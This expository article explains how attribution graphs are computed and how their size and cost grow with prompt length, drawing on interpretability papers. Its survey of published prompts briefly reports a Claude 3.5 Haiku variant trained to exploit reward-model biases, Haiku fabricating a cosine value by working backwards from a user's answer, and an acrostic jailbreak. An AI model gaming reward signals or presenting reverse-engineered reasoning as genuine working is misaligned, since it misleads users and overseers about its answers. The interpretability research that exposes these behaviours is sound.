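# How attribution graphs grow with prompt length, and how they are kept small

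## What an attribution graph is and how one is computed

An attribution graph is a map of the internal steps a language model took to produce one output token from one prompt. Its nodes represent the prompt's tokens, the concepts that became active inside the model, and the candidate next tokens. Each edge has a number that measures how much one node raised or lowered another's value. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight production model. The graph grows with every token of the prompt, which makes long prompts hard to trace.

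Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin". The model might get there in two steps, as a person would, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised a similar sentence during training. The answer would be the same either way, so researchers use an attribution graph to look at the steps inside the model. In the graph for this prompt, Lindsey and colleagues found a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that skips Texas.

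### Inside the model

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks, and each token occupies one position. The Dallas prompt fills eleven positions in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. The positions are numbered 0 to 10, with a start-of-text marker at 0, "capital" at 4, "Dallas" at 9 and "is" at 10. At the last position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next, and converts the scores into probabilities.

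In between, the model runs a stack of layers. At each position it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as the learned embedding of that position's token. Each layer adds to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, later layers can still use what an early layer contributed.

Each layer has two main components. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works within one position, passing the vector through a large set of artificial neurons and adding the result to the stream. Attention moves information between positions. A layer contains several attention heads, and at each position, each head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, called the attention pattern. The head multiplies the vectors at those positions by a fixed matrix, then takes their weighted average. The model predicts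 the next word at "is", which is position 10, so any information it has computed about Dallas at position 9 must move there through attention. Before each component, the model also normalises the vector, dividing it by a number that depends on the vector's size.

### Features and transcoders

Attribution graphs use features as nodes rather than MLP neurons. A single neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. A feature is a learned unit, often tied to a recognisable concept, that is active at only a few token positions. Researchers label a feature by reading the passages of text on which it is most active, so a label such as "Texas" is a human judgement about those passages.

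Features come from a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate an MLP. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) imitates the MLP of a single layer. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which traces graphs in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, writes it in two equations:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ′ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the vector that enters the MLP, z is the list of feature activations, and ĥ′ is the transcoder's reconstruction of the MLP's output. Each feature has an encoder vector (its row of W_enc), which sets the direction in h that it responds to, and a decoder vector (its column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The b terms are constants. The function f sets negative values, and in some versions small positive ones, to zero. The transcoder is trained to reconstruct the output closely with a penalty on feature activity, so only a few of its many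 features are active at a time. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features across all layers, and Ameisen and colleagues say that on the order of a hundred are active at any one position.

That transcoder is a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction of a given MLP's output is the sum of what all features at that layer and below write to it. Several MLPs in a row often amplify the same early signal. A per-layer transcoder (PLT) then needs a feature for that signal at each layer, while a CLT can use just one, which makes graphs smaller and paths shorter. However, a CLT has more decoder parameters than a PLT, by a factor of roughly half the model's number of layers, or about nine in an 18-layer model. In *circuit-tracer*,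 Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present an open-source library of the same name that supports both kinds, and they note that CLTs give sparser circuits but are harder to train.

### The local replacement model

Replacing the MLPs with transcoders produces a network that can be studied in the model's place, but reconstruction errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer research model, using prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With their largest CLT, the substitute network produced the same next token as the original on half of these prompts. That agreement is impressive for a network built from sparse features, but far too low for explaining a particular answer.

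So for each prompt they build a local replacement model. As before, it has transcoders in place of the MLPs, but it takes its attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original model's run on that prompt and holds them fixed. At every layer and position, it also adds back the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output, so that its outputs match the original model's exactly. The model is "local" because the errors and attention patterns are specific to one prompt, and both change if Dallas is replaced with Oakland.

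The exact match does not establish that the original model reaches Austin by the route in the graph, because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder missed. Researchers test this by intervening on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and activated California features in their place, the model answered "Sacramento". Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the Texas activations by −4 and setting the California ones to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%.

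### Nodes

The graph has four types of node.

| Node | What it stands for | In the Dallas graph | Incoming edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The embedding of one prompt token | "Dallas" at position 9 | No |
| Feature | One feature active at one position | A "Texas" feature at position 9 | Yes |
| Error | What the transcoder missed at one layer and position | The unexplained part of one MLP's output at "Dallas" | No |
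| Logit | One candidate for the next token | "Austin" | Yes |

A feature node is a feature at a particular position, so a feature active at ten positions would give ten nodes. In the graph that Hanna and colleagues published for the Dallas prompt, feature 15589 of layer 20, which they group under "Texas", has one node at position 9 ("Dallas") and another at position 10 ("is"). The two nodes can have different activations, and they certainly have different inputs. Attention only carries information forward through the text, so the node at "is" can receive information from "Dallas", but not the reverse.

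Error nodes mark where the explanation runs out. They send edges to other nodes and receive none, and nobody can interpret them.

Ameisen and colleagues include logit nodes for the most probable next tokens until these cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten. In the cases they studied, fewer than three were enough. These tokens are all candidates for the same position, so each graph explains a single output token. Explaining the next word after "Austin" would take a new graph, on a text one token longer. In a review of the method, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations call attribution graphs "execution traces", which can show how a model added 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

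### Edge weights

An edge runs from a source node s to a target node t and measures the direct effect of the one on the other. For a source that is a feature, its weight is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the effect on the target of one unit of that activation. Ameisen and colleagues call w a virtual weight, because no single parameter of the model holds it. With per-layer transcoders it is a product of three factors, as *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out for a model that takes in images as well as text:

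w(s→t) = (decoder vector of s)ᵀ · J · (encoder vector of t)

The source writes its decoder vector into the residual stream, and the target responds to its encoder vector. The frozen Jacobian, J, is a matrix of derivatives that describes how a change in the stream at the source's layer and position affects the stream at the target's. With a cross-layer transcoder, the source writes at several layers, so w is a sum with one product of decoder vector, J and encoder vector for each layer the source writes to before the target.

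J is the sum over all paths a signal can take from one feature to a later one. At each layer, the signal can stay at its position unchanged or pass through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's attention weight and fixed matrix. For example, a path from a Texas feature at "Dallas" (position 9) to a later feature at "is" (position 10) that promotes the word "Austin" must cross between the two positions through a head at some layer. If that head, at "is", gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.4, that crossing multiplies the signal by 0.4 and by the head's matrix.

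Freezing is what makes these numbers add up. In the ordinary model, a stronger Texas signal could also shift the attention weights and the normalisation denominators, so doubling the signal would not double its effect, and there would be no unique way to divide the credit among sources. With patterns and denominators held constant, everything between source and target consists of additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. A feature's pre-activation, its value before the function f, is then the sum of its incoming edges:

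h_t = Σ A(s→t)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "Austin" feature receives +3.0 from a Texas feature, +2.0 from a feature for naming capitals, −0.5 from the token "Dallas" and +0.7 from an error node. Its pre-activation is 5.2, and each source's share is exact. The formula printed in *Circuit Tracing* has w under the sum, though the paper's definition of an edge calls for A. Strictly, the pre-activation also includes a constant from the b terms, which *DifFRACT* (2026), an adaptation of the method to image generators, states explicitly. Because the method freezes the attention weights, it can't explain why they took the values they did.

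### Computing the graph

Computing an attribution graph takes one forward pass and then many backward passes. A backward pass starts from one number in the network and computes its derivatives with respect to everything that came before it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes the procedure for per-layer transcoders, which is outlined below.

1. Run the model on the prompt once. Save the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators, and the input and output of every MLP at every position.
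2. Feed the saved MLP inputs to the transcoders. List every feature with an activation above zero, together with its layer and position. Subtract the reconstructions from the true MLP outputs to get the error vectors, and pick the logit nodes.
3. Choose one target node and insert its input vector as a gradient at the point where the target reads from the residual stream. For a feature this is its encoder vector. For a logit such as "Austin" it is the vector with which the model scores that word, minus the average of those vectors over the whole vocabulary.
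4. Run a backward pass from there to the bottom of the model, with stop-gradients on the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators and the MLP outputs. A stop-gradient is an instruction to treat a quantity as a constant.
5. At each possible source, take the dot product of the gradient that arrives there with what the source wrote: the embedding for a token, the error vector for an error node, the activation times the decoder vector for a feature. The results are the weights of all edges into the target.
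6. Write them into the target's row of the adjacency matrix, the table with a row for each target and a column for each source. Then return to step 3 with the next target.

The stop-gradient on the MLP outputs limits each edge to a direct effect. Without it, the backward pass from the "Austin" feature would run through the MLPs in between, and the edge from the token "Dallas" would include its indirect effect through the Texas feature. The stop-gradient separates that route into two edges, one into the Texas feature and one out of it, so a reader can see the intermediate step.

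One pass is enough for a whole row because it computes the gradient at every earlier layer and position, and each source then needs only a dot product. The older alternative was to switch off the active features one at a time and rerun the model after each, which Hanna and colleagues say takes a lot of compute even for small models. Each target still needs its own pass, because a gradient started from two targets together would give the sum of their rows, which could not be separated.

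Computing an attribution graph takes one backward pass per target node. Token and error nodes need none because they have no incoming edges. A graph with 1,000 feature nodes and 2 logit nodes takes 1,002 backward passes, nearly all of them for features. Ameisen and colleagues accordingly say that the computation grows linearly with the number of active features in the prompt.

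## Counting nodes, edges, backward passes and memory from 10 to 10,000 tokens

The size of an attribution graph depends mostly on the prompt length in tokens, T, and the average number of features active at one token position, L0. For a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), L0 is added up across all layers. Ameisen and colleagues report an L0 of 88 for the largest CLT they trained on their 18-layer research model, and 235 for the largest they trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

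The table below scales these averages to four prompt lengths. Ten tokens is about the length of the Dallas prompt, 100 is a paragraph, 1,000 is roughly two pages, and 10,000 is a long report or a long conversation with a chatbot. All the figures are calculated from the published averages, not measured from actual graphs.

| | 10 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
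| Feature nodes, L0 = 88 | 880 | 8,800 | 88,000 | 880,000 |
| Feature nodes, L0 = 235 | 2,350 | 23,500 | 235,000 | 2.35 million |
| Edges between features, L0 = 88 | 194,000 | 19.4 million | 1.94 billion | 194 billion |
| Edges between features, L0 = 235 | 1.38 million | 138 million | 13.8 billion | 1.38 trillion |
| Memory for the matrix, L0 = 88 | 3.1 MB | 310 MB | 31 GB | 3.1 TB |
| Memory for the matrix, L0 = 235 | 22 MB | 2.2 GB | 221 GB | 22 TB |
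| Passes × positions, L0 = 88 | 8,800 | 880,000 | 88 million | 8.8 billion |
| Passes × positions, L0 = 235 | 23,500 | 2.35 million | 235 million | 23.5 billion |

The table has no separate row for backward passes because there is one for each feature node and logit. When the prompt becomes ten times longer, the number of nodes and passes grows tenfold, and everything else in the table grows a hundredfold.

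### Nodes

The full graph has

nodes = L0·T + L·T + T + logits

where L is the number of layers that have a transcoder. The terms count the feature nodes, the error nodes (one for each layer and position), the token nodes, and the logits, of which there are at most ten at any prompt length. The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT has 17 layers, and each position adds 88 + 17 + 1 = 106 nodes. A 1,000-token prompt would have about 106,000 nodes, 83% of them features. Anthropic has not published the number of layers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, so the table covers features only.

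Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define nodes the same way in *Cross-Layer TopK*, for an open CLT they trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer Alibaba model. Their CLT has exactly 360 active features per token, so each position adds 360 + 36 + 1 = 397 nodes, 91% of them features.

Repetition in the text doesn't reduce the number of nodes. A long document about Texas would have a new set of Texas nodes at each place Texas comes up.

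### Edges

An edge must run from an earlier layer to a later one, and its source must be at the same position as its target or an earlier one. Any two feature nodes have two cells in the adjacency matrix, one for each direction. If the nodes are in different layers, the layer rule excludes one of these cells. The position rule excludes the other when the lower-layer node comes later in the text, which happens about half the time. With N feature nodes, about N²/4 of the N² cells can therefore hold an edge.

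The exact share, for features spread evenly over layers and positions, is

(L − 1)/(2L) × (T + 1)/(2T)

The share of ordered node pairs that can have an edge differs a little from a quarter. Ruling out edges between nodes in the same layer lowers it, and allowing edges between nodes at the same position raises it. For the 18-layer model's CLT, the share is 26% at 10 tokens and just under 24% at 1,000.

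Features are spread unevenly over layers. Zhuo and colleagues found 12 to 14 active features in most of layers 10 to 22 of their model, with a peak of 14.36 in layer 16, and only 0.90 in the last layer. This barely changes the result, because it affects only the number of pairs that share a layer. If p is a layer's share of all active features, the layer rule leaves (1 − Σp²)/2 of the pairs, where the sum runs over the layers. The sum can't be larger than the largest p, which here is 14.36/360, or 4%. So the layer rule leaves at least 48% of pairs, compared with 48.6% for an even spread over 36 layers. Zhuo and colleagues also trained a CLT with a JumpReLU, an activation function that sets every value below a learned threshold to zero. Its features are more concentrated, with up to 28.49 of 452 in one layer, but the rule still leaves at least 46.8% of pairs. A quarter of N² is a safe estimate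 in both cases.

The estimate also agrees with Ameisen and colleagues' observation that the number of edges can grow to the millions even for short prompts. With 235 features per token, a 10-token prompt has 2,350 feature nodes and about 1.4 million possible edges between them. The 18-layer model, with 88 features per token, passes a million edges at 21 tokens, including edges from error and token nodes, which add about a fifth to the total.

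Before pruning, nearly all the possible edges exist. Ordinary attention gives at least a little weight to every earlier position, so some signal passes from almost any source to almost any later target. Ameisen and colleagues describe the local replacement model as a very large fully connected network that spans the tokens. Most of its edges are tiny, but a program has to compute the edges to identify the tiny ones.

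### Memory

A dense matrix has a cell for every pair of nodes, whether or not an edge is possible. With 32-bit numbers, each cell takes four bytes, so the matrix over the feature nodes takes

memory = 4N² = 4 · L0² · T² bytes

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the adjacency matrix takes up 22 MB at 10 tokens and 22 TB at 10,000. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. The matrix would fill it at about 600 tokens, leaving no room for the model. Hanna and colleagues also warn that active features grow linearly with input length and that the adjacency matrix becomes "prohibitively large".

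The actual matrix is somewhat larger than 4N² because error nodes and tokens need columns but not rows. The 18-layer model has 106 columns for every 88 rows, so the matrix takes 20% more memory.

Saving memory makes room for only modestly longer prompts, because memory grows with the square of the prompt length. Storing only the quarter of cells where an edge is possible would cut memory by at most a factor of four, which would double the length that fits. For Haiku's features on an H100, the limit would rise from about 600 tokens to about 1,200. If the program stores the edges as a list, it must also record each edge's source, and if that takes four extra bytes per edge, the saving falls to a factor of two. Using 16-bit numbers also halves the memory, which makes room for a prompt about 40% longer.

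A program could instead write each row to disk as soon as its backward pass finishes, so the GPU never has to hold the whole matrix. The matrix would still take up 22 TB of disk at 10,000 tokens, and the pruning step, which adds computation of its own, would have to read the rows back to calculate each node's influence.

### The number of passes and the total work

The total work of tracing a graph grows faster than the prompt length T. Ameisen and colleagues say the computation is linear in the number of active features, which is proportional to T. That describes the number of backward passes, so a prompt ten times longer needs ten times as many, but each pass also processes more tokens.

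For a single prompt, the linear rule holds exactly. Every pass runs through the same text, so tracing twice as many features takes twice the work. In a longer prompt, each pass also takes more work. A backward pass from a feature near the end of a 1,000-token prompt computes derivatives at about 1,000 positions, compared with 10 in a 10-token prompt. With a hundred times as many passes, each over a hundred times as many positions, the longer prompt takes 10,000 times the work.

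A backward pass only has to cover the positions up to its target, since later positions can't affect the target. Skipping them saves about half the work on average, but the fraction saved is the same at every prompt length, so the total work still grows quadratically.

Two further costs belong in the formula. One comes from attention. Even with the attention patterns frozen, each pass has to carry the gradient from every position back to all the earlier positions it attended to. The number of such pairs grows with T². The other cost is the dot products that turn the gradient into edge weights, of which a CLT needs several for each pair of source and target. Put together:

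one backward pass ≈ αT + βT²

total work ≈ L0·T·(αT + βT²) + γ·L0²·T²

Here α is the work at one position, which is mostly multiplication by the attention heads' fixed matrices. The work for one pair of positions is β, and the work for the dot products between one source and one target is γ. The total therefore has terms that grow as T² and T³.

The prompt length at which the T³ part matters depends on d, the length of the residual stream vectors. In a standard layer, the fixed matrices take about 2d² multiplications per position, and carrying the gradient between positions takes about d·T/2. The two are equal when T is about 4d. Models with a few billion parameters typically have vectors of 2,500 to 5,000 numbers, so they reach this point at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens. The work therefore grows roughly with the square of the prompt length up to 1,000 tokens, and by 10,000 attention has begun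 to add substantially to it. Ameisen and colleagues say that the backward passes account for most of the computation, and the dot products don't overtake them on longer prompts because both grow at least as fast as T².

The last two rows of the table multiply the number of passes by the number of positions to give a rough measure of total work, excluding the attention term. For Haiku at 10,000 tokens, a single graph explaining one output token comes to 23.5 billion positions. That is more than the about 16 billion tokens Ameisen and colleagues used to train the whole CLT for that model, though training does more work per token because it also has to run and update the transcoder.

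In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which uses inputs of a sentence or two and at most 7,500 feature nodes, computing a graph takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model (0.6 billion parameters) and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model. At the larger model's rate, the 235,000 passes for a 1,000-token prompt would take between half an hour and an hour, and the 2.35 million for a 10,000-token prompt would take five to ten hours. Both estimates are surely too low, because each pass would span 1,000 or 10,000 positions rather than a few dozen.

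Generating graphs for many prompts takes a lot of compute, even when the prompts are short. Ameisen and colleagues limited their evaluation to 260 prompts for this reason. Zhuo and colleagues scored each of their CLTs on 100 prompts, which they called "a substantial evaluation".

### Running passes in batches

A GPU can run many backward passes at once. The program makes a separate copy of the gradient for each target and sends them through the model together, as it would with a batch of different texts. The copies never mix, so each target still gets its own row.

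Batching saves a lot of time on short prompts. A single pass over 10 positions uses only a small part of a GPU's capacity and spends much of its time loading the model's weights from memory. A batch of 256 targets loads the weights only once, and the 2,350 features of a 10-token prompt fit in about 10 batches.

Batching doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, however, because each target's gradient still has to go through every layer and position. It also takes memory in proportion to the length of the prompt. If the gradient at each position is a vector of 4,096 32-bit numbers, the gradients for 256 targets at one layer take 42 MB for 10 tokens and 42 GB for 10,000 tokens. The program would therefore have to use smaller batches for long prompts, which also need the most passes. Batching also helps less on long prompts because a few targets are enough to keep the GPU busy.

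Timings on short prompts can therefore be misleading. Going from 10 tokens to 50 may take much less than 25 times as long, because the GPU has spare capacity at 10. Once the GPU is fully occupied, the time should grow in proportion to the amount of computation, which is at least quadratic in prompt length. Splitting the rows across more GPUs would shorten the run, since no row depends on another, but the total GPU hours would be the same.

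### Whether L0 stays constant along a text

These counts assume that the average L0 is the same for a prompt of 10 tokens and one of 10,000. For some transcoders that is true by design. Zhuo and colleagues' method, Cross-Layer TopK, ranks the features of all layers together at each token and keeps the 360 with the highest scores. A 10,000-token prompt would therefore have 3.6 million feature nodes, regardless of its content.

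Most published transcoders have no such rule. With a JumpReLU, the number of active features can vary from token to token, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gemma Scope*, their paper on the sparse networks that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Ameisen and colleagues measured both of their averages on JumpReLU CLTs.

Lieberum and colleagues tested the effect of position on sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct the same vector they read. They plotted reconstruction loss rather than L0. The loss starts near zero and rises rapidly over the first few tokens. For autoencoders trained on MLP outputs, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly over the rest of the text. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that MLPs mostly do local work that needs little context, such as detecting short word sequences. If that is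 right, there is no obvious reason for L0 to climb steadily through a long document. This evidence is indirect, because a JumpReLU network could keep its loss steady by activating more features.

Zhuo and colleagues discarded tokens with unusually large activations from both training and evaluation. Almost all of these were the first token of a sequence, so we can infer little about that position from the reported averages. The first token makes up a tenth of a 10-token prompt but a negligible part of a 1,000-token one, so the averages are probably least reliable for the shortest prompts in the table.

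L0 seems to depend more on the kind of text than on its length. *MedGemma Circuit Tools*, a set of transcoders and code for a medical version of Google's Gemma, reports that one single-layer transcoder had an L0 of 27.1 on medical reports like those in the training data, 34.7 on Wikipedia articles and 60.1 on clinical questions. The questions would give 2.2 times as many nodes in that layer as reports of the same length. If every layer behaved the same way, they would give nearly five times as many edges. A long prompt often mixes several kinds of text, such as instructions, a document and a question about it, so its average L0 could differ a good deal from the published one.

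### Per-layer transcoders

L0 means something different for per-layer transcoders (PLTs), where it counts the active features in a single layer. The graph contains features from all the layers, so the L0 used in the formulas should be the sum over layers. In a model with 26 layers, an L0 of 50 per layer comes to 1,300 features per token, compared with Haiku's 235.

The open transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, are of this kind. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders* offers three for layer 6, with average L0 values of 95, 176 and 329. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs, uses a set for this model whose layer-8 transcoder has an L0 of 52. If every layer had an L0 of 52, the total would be 1,352 active features per token. The 11-token Dallas prompt in Hanna and colleagues' graph would then have nearly 15,000 active features and about 55 million possible edges,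 and its matrix would take 885 MB. At Haiku's 235 features per token, the matrix for the same prompt would take 27 MB.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides transcoders for every layer of the newer Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the release for one of the 4-billion-parameter models, Google labels the transcoders by target L0, the average number of features active per token: 10 to 20 is "small", 30 to 60 is "medium" and 60 to 150 is "large". The model has 34 layers, so even the small setting gives 340 to 680 active features per token. The collection has cross-layer transcoders only for the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter models, so tracing a larger Gemma 3 model with it requires the per-layer kind.

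The table below compares these figures at 1,000 tokens. The Gemma rows are estimates that assume a similar L0 in every layer.

| Transcoder | L0 per layer | L0 over all layers | Feature nodes | Memory for the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model, CLT | about 5 | 88 | 88,000 | 31 GB |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, CLT | not published | 235 | 235,000 | 221 GB |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, TopK CLT | 10 | 360 | 360,000 | 518 GB |
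| Qwen3-8B-Base, JumpReLU CLT | about 13 | 452 | 452,000 | 817 GB |
| Gemma 3 4B, "small" PLTs | 10–20 | 340–680 | 340,000–680,000 | 0.5–1.8 TB |
| Gemma 2 2B, PLTs like layer 8 | 52 | 1,352 | 1.35 million | 7.3 TB |
| Gemma 3 4B, "large" PLTs | 60–150 | 2,040–5,100 | 2.0–5.1 million | 17–104 TB |

The choice of transcoder can thus matter as much as the length of the prompt. A 100-token prompt with 1,352 features per token has about as many feature nodes as a 575-token prompt with 235. This comparison doesn't isolate the difference between CLTs and PLTs, because the models also differ and L0 is partly a choice. Ameisen and colleagues aimed for an L0 in the low hundreds after checking which settings gave interpretable results in their graph interface. Developers can also miss their target. Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 with their JumpReLU CLT and ended at 452, which means 58% more edges.

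Training a transcoder with a lower L0 therefore makes room for longer prompts. Halving the features per token cuts memory to a quarter, or allows a prompt twice as long in the same memory. But the reconstruction is less accurate, and more of the graph comes from error nodes. Zhuo and colleagues trained CLTs with 180 to 720 active features per token and found that doubling the number lowers the share of variance the CLT fails to explain by about 9%. By the same rule, going from 360 features to 180 would raise that share from 27% to just under 30%. This seems a small loss of accuracy for a fourfold saving in memory, although they didn't report how the graphs change over that range.

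*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) reports a much lower L0 of 1.4. Its adapters have a narrower task than ordinary transcoders because they capture only how the MLPs of a reasoning model differ from those of the model it came from. Even if the 1.4 is a count for each layer, a 30-layer model would have only about 42 active features per token. At 1,000 tokens, that gives 42,000 feature nodes and a matrix of about 7 GB. The study used such an adapter to trace why a reasoning model wrote "Wait" partway through a response. The graph contained features that promote hesitation, which received some input from features for the prompt's formatting and the rest directly from the token embeddings. The graph had no feature nodes for anything the original model's own MLPs contributed in between.

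## Anthropic's published graphs and the length of their prompts

The graphs Anthropic published in March 2025 cover prompts of about 4 to 110 tokens. At 110 tokens, a full graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku would have about 26,000 feature nodes and a 2.7 GB matrix, which fits easily on one data-centre GPU, so memory can't be the reason the prompts were so short. The time needed to read a graph and the kinds of behaviour Anthropic chose to study seem to matter at least as much as the computation needed to produce a graph.

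### How long the prompts are

The two March papers print their prompts without token counts. The counts below treat each word, number, punctuation mark and line break as one token. They cover everything before the token that the graph explains, including any text the model had already written.

| Text before the traced token | Model | Traced token | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "calc: 36+59=" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "95" | 6 |
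| "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" | 18-layer model | "DAG" | 8 |
| "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" | 18-layer model | "basketball" | 8 |
| "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Austin" | 10 |
| Two sentences about visiting Aunt Sally | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Sally" | 14 |
| A rhyming couplet, up to its last word | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "rabbit" | 22 |
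| A multiple-choice question on the end of World War II | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "B" | 32 |
| A jailbreak that hides a word in an acrostic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "mix" or "I" | 45 |
| A question about law schools and most of the answer | A retrained Claude 3.5 Haiku | "Remember" | 75 |
| A cosine problem and part of the working | Claude 3.5 Haiku | "8" | 110 |

The rule gives 10 tokens for the Dallas prompt, which matches the ten positions the prompt fills in Gemma 2 2B after the start-of-text marker. Tokenizers split rare words and long numbers into fragments, so the counts for the longer prompts are probably a little low. The rule gives 107 for the cosine problem, which is rounded up because the problem contains the number 23423 three times. The acronym gets one extra token because, according to Ameisen and colleagues, their tokenizer marks capitals with a special "Caps Lock" token.

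The shortest prompts are single facts or sums. Ameisen and colleagues also list sixteen simple prompts they used while developing the method. These range in length from four tokens, for "5 + 3 =", to about 24, for a fragment of Python code.

The two longest prompts are long because the behaviour appears partway through an answer. In the cosine problem, a user asks for floor(5cos(23423)), says they got 4 by hand, and asks for brief step-by-step working. Haiku can't calculate this cosine directly, but it writes that the value is about 0.8. Lindsey and colleagues traced the digit 8 and found that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by the 5 it was about to multiply by. When they suppressed the features along this path, the model became less likely to write 8.

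The law-school example uses a version of Haiku that Anthropic trained to exploit known biases in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. After listing five law schools, this model starts a new paragraph with "Remember" and tells the user to call 911 if they ever witness a crime. The graph connects that word to features for reward-model biases. Suppressing these features cut the share of sampled answers that mention 911 from 42% to 6%. So the method has given readable and testable results at around 100 tokens, at least for one well-chosen token in each text.

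*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's follow-up that July, uses only short prompts in its main examples. It adds an account of why the model attends where it does. It reuses the Aunt Sally sentences, the multiple-choice question and a French prompt of about eight tokens asking for the opposite of "petit". The earlier graphs had left the answers to these prompts unexplained. The replications that Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe in their joint review also use short prompts, such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The review reports that people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia by then, but does not give their lengths.

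### The evaluation on 260 prompts

For their quantitative tests, Ameisen and colleagues used short random passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, excluding its books, rather than prompts they wrote themselves. In each passage they traced a token that the 18-layer model predicted correctly but without great confidence. One passage, apparently from a patent, reads "arrangement, the optical fiber 104 is optically", and the traced token is "coupled". The five sample passages they print have 8 to 28 tokens, averaging 21.

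The set has only 260 prompts because of the computation required, but there were several times as many graphs, since each prompt needed a new one for every transcoder in the comparison. The comparison covered CLTs of several sizes, per-layer transcoders, and a baseline that used the model's own neurons. The average scores are for unpruned graphs, so each graph presumably had to be computed in full.

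The computation needed would rise quickly with longer prompts. It can be measured by multiplying each prompt's number of backward passes by its number of positions. If the five printed prompts are typical, tracing all 260 with the largest CLT comes to about 11 million by this measure. A single 1,000-token prompt comes to 88 million, eight times as much.

Some checks required even more computation. To test whether the graphs predict what happens when a feature is removed, Ameisen and colleagues took only 20 prompts and switched off every feature in turn, rerunning the model each time.

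The published averages therefore describe text about a sentence long. They don't show whether error nodes would take up a similar share of the graph at 1,000 tokens or a much larger one. Choosing passages at random avoids the bias of picking ones with clear explanations, but it doesn't make the averages applicable to longer prompts.

### Why the prompts are short

Lindsey and colleagues address length most directly in a list headed "When Do Our Methods Not Work?", which includes long prompts among six situations where their graphs fail to give insight. They attribute this partly to engineering, since they had not scaled the method to prompts "longer than about a hundred tokens". They call the other part fundamental, because long prompts can produce more complicated graphs with more steps. The longest prompts in the table are close to a hundred tokens.

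#### Computation

Lindsey and colleagues don't say which engineering problem limited them to a hundred tokens. At the speed that *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports for a 14-billion-parameter model, the 26,000 backward passes for a 110-token prompt would take roughly four to seven minutes, possibly somewhat longer. Haiku's size is unknown, so its graphs could take much longer. Even so, the limit seems to reflect what their software could handle at the time, not a length beyond which the computation is impossible.

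Ameisen and colleagues also describe a variant for longer prompts that computes only the most influential part of the graph, which suggests they expected to need it. The evidence that the computation required limited the number of graphs is quite strong, since they say so about the 260 prompts. The evidence that it limited the length of each prompt is weaker, and rests mainly on the one remark about engineering.

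#### The reader's time

Even after pruning, an attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, which Ameisen and colleagues call too much to interpret all at once. A researcher has to label the features one at a time and follow the strongest edges between them.

Many features also have to be combined before the graph makes sense. In the acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the initial D matters for the answer, so the researchers merged them into one group, which they call a supernode. They tried to automate this step by clustering the features, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed.

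Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, though follow-up experiments can take longer. These estimates are the tool builders' impressions rather than measurements from a study, and a newcomer would surely be slower. The researchers also used an interactive interface designed for the purpose, which they consider one of their most important contributions.

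Lindsey and colleagues say that understanding a graph for a longer or more complex prompt "can be out of reach entirely". They ask readers to imagine an unlabeled graph ten times the size. If reading time grew in proportion to the number of nodes, such a graph would take 10 to 20 hours to read. It would probably take longer, because the number of edges grows faster than the number of nodes.

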